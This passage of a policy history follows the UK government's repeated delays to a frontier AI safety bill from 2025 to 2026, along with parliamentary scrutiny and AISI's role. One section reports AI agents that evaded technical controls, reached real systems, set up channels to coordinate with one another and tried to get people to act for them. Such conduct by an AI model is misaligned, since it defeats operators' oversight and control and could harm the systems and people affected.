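Without a law, the government depended on the companies keeping their word. Clark wrote on 7 July that the government expected all the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments "to stand by their agreements", and that AISI was talking to the major developers about them (UK Parliament). Two weeks later, Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety document it had agreed to publish. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting testing on a statutory basis. Vallance praised AISI's work with the companies but did not answer his question about the law.

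### Why the government delayed

Several press reports linked the delay to the United States. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed it to fear of a backlash from President Trump's new administration, which opposed strict AI regulation. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*, reported that Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, had the same worry. The article also reported that anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please Washington.

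The timing fits, since ministers were still promising to consult "shortly" in the week before Trump took office and had switched to "in due course" by February. But the consultation was already six months late by then. When an MP asked Vallance whether Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting, he avoided the question by replying that there was no bill yet. He did say that it would be "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke rules, and that Britain was working with both the US and the EU.

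Britain and the US both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February, but this is weaker evidence of American pressure. In a letter, the culture minister Baroness Twycross (2025) said the government had refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, and that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit. American pressure is a plausible reason for some of the delay, but no minister confirmed it on the record.

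Another explanation is that the bill's scope had grown. Tech Monitor relayed a report in June that Kyle now wanted a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Vallance's remarks partly support this. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), he told peers in April that the law would deal with cutting-edge AI, including artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work. By 21 July he was speaking of "a more widespread AI Bill", but he did not say it would cover copyright, on which the government had already consulted separately.

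Ministers explained the delay by saying they were refining the proposals, and Vallance said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". The Tony Blair Institute's paper had also advised against rushing and warned that some voluntary commitments would not translate easily into legal duties. Real technical work remained, including defining "frontier AI". But these difficulties were a better reason for taking time over a bill than for failing to start a consultation, which is how governments usually get help with such problems. Kyle had also made the task sound fairly simple in December, when he said he was only putting an existing code into law.

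The government's wording was also softening. In an answer published by UK Parliament, Vallance wrote on 2 July that the government was "looking at the case for legislation" that would meet its manifesto commitment. A year earlier, Kyle had presented that case as settled.

### September 2025

Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further* (2025) that DSIT had produced neither the bill nor the consultation. She wrote that when she submitted a written question asking when it would consult on frontier AI, the department avoided answering and sent its usual paragraph about existing regulators. She wanted AISI to have a statutory footing and regulatory powers, which went further than Kyle's plan.

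Olney was right about the missing date, but she did not mention that Clark had told another MP in July to expect the consultation by the end of the year. She also quoted Kyle as saying on 26 July 2024 that the government "remain committed" to AI legislation. His written statement of that day does not contain those words, but Westminster Brief attributes them to a minister speaking in the Lords in June 2025.

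In her answer of 1 September, Clark defended the government's position by saying that regulators who knew their own fields were best placed to deal with most AI, and that departments were helping them build their expertise. That is a reasonable argument against a single regulator for every use of AI, but Olney had asked about frontier AI. Kyle had proposed a law in July 2024 because he thought the developers of frontier models needed requirements of their own.

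By the time Olney's article appeared on 9 September, the ministers responsible had left DSIT in the reshuffle that followed the resignation of Starmer's deputy, Angela Rayner. Kyle moved to the business department, Jones gave up her post at DSIT, and Clark left the government. Kendall took over DSIT and the unpublished consultation.

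## Kanishka Narayan, from junior minister to Cabinet, 2025 to 2026

Narayan took over Clark's AI work on 7 September 2025 with more experience of the subject than most new ministers have. He had been a civil servant, a banker at Lazard and a technology investor, and had advised Labour's front bench on technology in opposition. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* reported that Downing Street seemed to have picked him for this background, and that the industry expected the delayed consultation on the frontier AI bill to open within weeks. Three months later, Narayan would not tell MPs whether or when it would open.

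### Test the models, regulate their use

Iqbal Mohamed, an MP who would challenge Narayan again in May 2026, secured a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. Replying in *AI Safety*, Narayan (2025) said regulators should deal with the "vast majority of AI" at the point of use, where the risk arises and action is most practical. He cited data protection, equality and competition law, and the Online Safety Act. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, interrupted to say she knew of no British case about the kind of algorithmic bias that worried her, and doubted the existing framework could deal with it. Narayan said nobody had pointed out a gap in equality law to him, but he would look at one if she found it.

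He relied on AISI for frontier models. It had tested more than 30 of them by then, and companies used its findings to strengthen their safeguards, such as those meant to stop models from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also described a new criminal offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material.

Clark had told an MP in July to expect the consultation on the promised bill by the end of the year. With three weeks of the year left, Narayan said that the government did "not speculate on legislation" and would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation".

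He explained his position more fully on 25 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He said AISI would examine models before release and work with companies to reduce the risks, and regulators would enforce the law afterwards. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Narayan could think only of the legal conditions on automated decisions about people. She pointed out that medicines need approval in advance, and he answered that AI was more like the internet. She later told him that none of the three regulators who had appeared before the committee had the power to forbid a new AI product.

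Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had ever searched systematically for gaps in AI regulation. Narayan had not seen an analysis covering all of AI, but he gave an example of a gap that ministers had found and were acting on. Some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, so the government was seeking powers in another bill to cover them.

Speed is the main advantage of legislating harm by harm, as the chatbot example shows. But the method depends on somebody noticing the harm, and Narayan told Onwurah that he looked for cases where people's experiences revealed a gap. That works much less well for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Narayan preferred to regulate at the point of use, but he was willing to bind developers directly when the harm was specific enough. He told the committee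 that the child abuse offence would make model developers criminally liable.

Onwurah also asked about Kyle's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said that AISI had better access to unreleased models than any similar body in the world, and that he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform". He promised to keep the question under review.

Narayan had just returned from an AI summit in Delhi and was pleased with how the international discussion had changed. He said the Bletchley summit had been "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risks and opportunities, whereas governments were now discussing harms people were already experiencing. When he answered Mohamed in the Commons on 20 May, he again started with existing regulation.

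### Promotion and the end of DSIT

Narayan joined the Cabinet on 20 July 2026, when Burnham abolished DSIT, and could then argue for or against a frontier AI law there himself.

Narayan's new job covers two departments. Onwurah's letter to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), is addressed to him at both the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Other people are also responsible for parts of AI policy. In his written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan named the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport as a partner in planning for AI incidents and said that the Security Minister would present the government's approach to cyber security. Lord Vallance chairs an AI Taskforce that reports directly to Burnham.

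The Institute for Government has long argued that breaking up departments costs money and distracts officials. There is still a case for this reorganisation. In February Narayan could not tell Onwurah whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps in their rules, and a minister in the Cabinet Office is better placed to find out. But an MP who wants to know why there is no frontier AI bill now has at least three people to ask: Narayan, Vallance and the prime minister.

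### The summer's AI agent incidents

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended. Some got around technical controls and reached real computer systems outside the test. Others set up channels to coordinate with each other, or tried to get people to do things for them.

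On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient. Narayan did not address that question in his statement to Parliament three days later, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He said that all the incidents had happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He also warned that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security if its capabilities outran the techniques for controlling it.

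Narayan added that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If compliance did not protect them, the most promising way to prevent a repeat is for developers to stop agents from getting out. He accepted that the developers' controls had not been robust enough but announced no new duty on them.

His statements of September and October mix things the government had done with things it was thinking about. The table separates them.

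| Subject | Done, funded or announced by 12 October | Still in planning or under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Government computer systems | Two pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments; ministers announced an urgent extension | A broader government capability for AI-assisted cyber defence |
| Response to AI agent incidents | £115 million committed to two programmes, one on this and one on AI and biosecurity | How government should respond when agents cause serious harm |
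| Security advice on AI agents | Practical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre in August | Stronger protections through a security framework, a statutory code or technical guidance |
| Essential services | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Lords | Changes to the regime, for example on reporting near misses |
| Frontier models | AISI testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by agreement | Ways to verify developers' claims independently, using British expertise in hardware |

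The largest figure for completed work is 1,352 vulnerabilities in the government's own software. Nothing in either column would require a frontier developer to give AISI a model.

Narayan's account of AISI's access had changed since February. In October he said the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praised AISI's record but wrote that its way of working had been under threat because it depended on the companies' goodwill. Narayan had said in February that he had seen no reason to reconsider AISI's design. Although AISI kept its access this time, the need to negotiate for it was such a reason.

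A legal right of access would have solved only part of the problem. If Parliament made testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, an American company might release it there late or not at all. Ministers would then have to decide how much delay to tolerate, a decision the voluntary system leaves mostly to the companies.

### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Pressure for legislation grew in September. On the 14th, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan in February, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. Two days later Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach. In his reply of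 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, referred Byrne to an article he had written for The Times, and said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Narayan sounded more decided at Labour's party conference. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", the design behind today's chatbots. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

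John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can lawfully train a model in Britain on material they own or have a licence to use. Buyers thought Narayan was describing the difficulty and cost of obtaining rights over the enormous quantity of text a frontier model needs.

A developer who copies protected work without permission may infringe copyright, but Buyers said that this was unlikely to be a crime. The owners generally have to sue. If they win, the court can award damages or order the copying to stop. They can also settle by selling the developer a licence. The state enforces a ban itself, whether or not any private owner objects, and nobody can pay for an exemption.

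In practice the gap between the two may be narrower than this suggests. A company planning to train on unlicensed text might well decide not to do it in Britain, and a court order could halt a project that went ahead. But the owners would have to prove where the copying happened. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed Breese to the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over its image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that it had taken place in Britain.

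The location of training is also the main weakness in Narayan's argument against legislating. Even if copyright law prevented all frontier training in Britain, companies could still train their models abroad and offer them to British users, as most do. Copyright law also does not restrict models according to how dangerous they are, so a developer with every licence it needed could lawfully train one capable of serious harm. If Parliament relaxed copyright to help British AI companies, Narayan's supposed ban would disappear.

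His older argument was better. Existing law covers many harms from AI, and a single bill covering all AI could duplicate rules that already work. But Labour had promised a narrow law for the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI, so objections to a general AI bill are weak arguments against it.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

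The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had a Labour majority, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It praised AISI but warned that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

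The committee listed ten gaps. Britain had not defined which harms and risks were unacceptable. AISI had no statutory right to see models, nobody independently verified companies' safety claims, and developers did not have to produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents afterwards. The government had no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. There were too few controls on how companies trained, contained and used models internally, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. Arrangements for compensating people were weak, and whistleblowers were poorly protected.

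The committee recommended ways to fill all ten gaps, including the lack of a power to stop a model. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which went well beyond Kyle's plan to write the companies' existing commitments into law.

Most of the companies concerned are in the United States and China and so, the committee acknowledged, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could still set conditions for supplying a model to British customers, much as product safety law does for imported goods. It could do far less about a model that a company in California used only for its own research. An international convention, the committee's fifth approach, matters more for those models. The committee asked for evidence on how Britain might secure one in 2027.

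Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee report, which gives ministers until mid-January 2027.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's four principles

In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by AISI's directors on 29 November, warned him about the pace of AI development. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees.

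The directors were worried that companies were using AI to build their next models. AISI's *Technical primer* (AI Security Institute) explains that better AI can do more research, which can produce better AI again, and calls this "recursive self-improvement" if the process ever needs no human help. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they also found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques.

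Their evidence included the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February it was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Also in February, Narayan had welcomed the move away from Bletchley's long-term questions. By the end of November, the prime minister had put one of those questions, whether people would keep control of AI, at the top of Britain's agenda for its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

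Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work, possibly from inside the companies. AI should be used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it.

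Byrne told Burnham that these echoed his committee's report, and they do on transparency and independent checks. However, the committee wanted Parliament to legislate. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but it contains no commitment to a British law on frontier developers. A G20 agreement would not bind those companies either unless national governments wrote it into their own laws, although it could reach developers that a British Act could not.

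Domestically, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Narayan promised to pass one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October he was considering changes to that regime to deal with near misses and loss of control. The amendment announced on 30 November commits ministers only to review whether the bill's rules should cover the government's own services.

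On 2 December, Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). The government plans to publish its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, to improve the defences of businesses and the public. By 5 December it had still not introduced the frontier AI bill that Labour promised in 2024.
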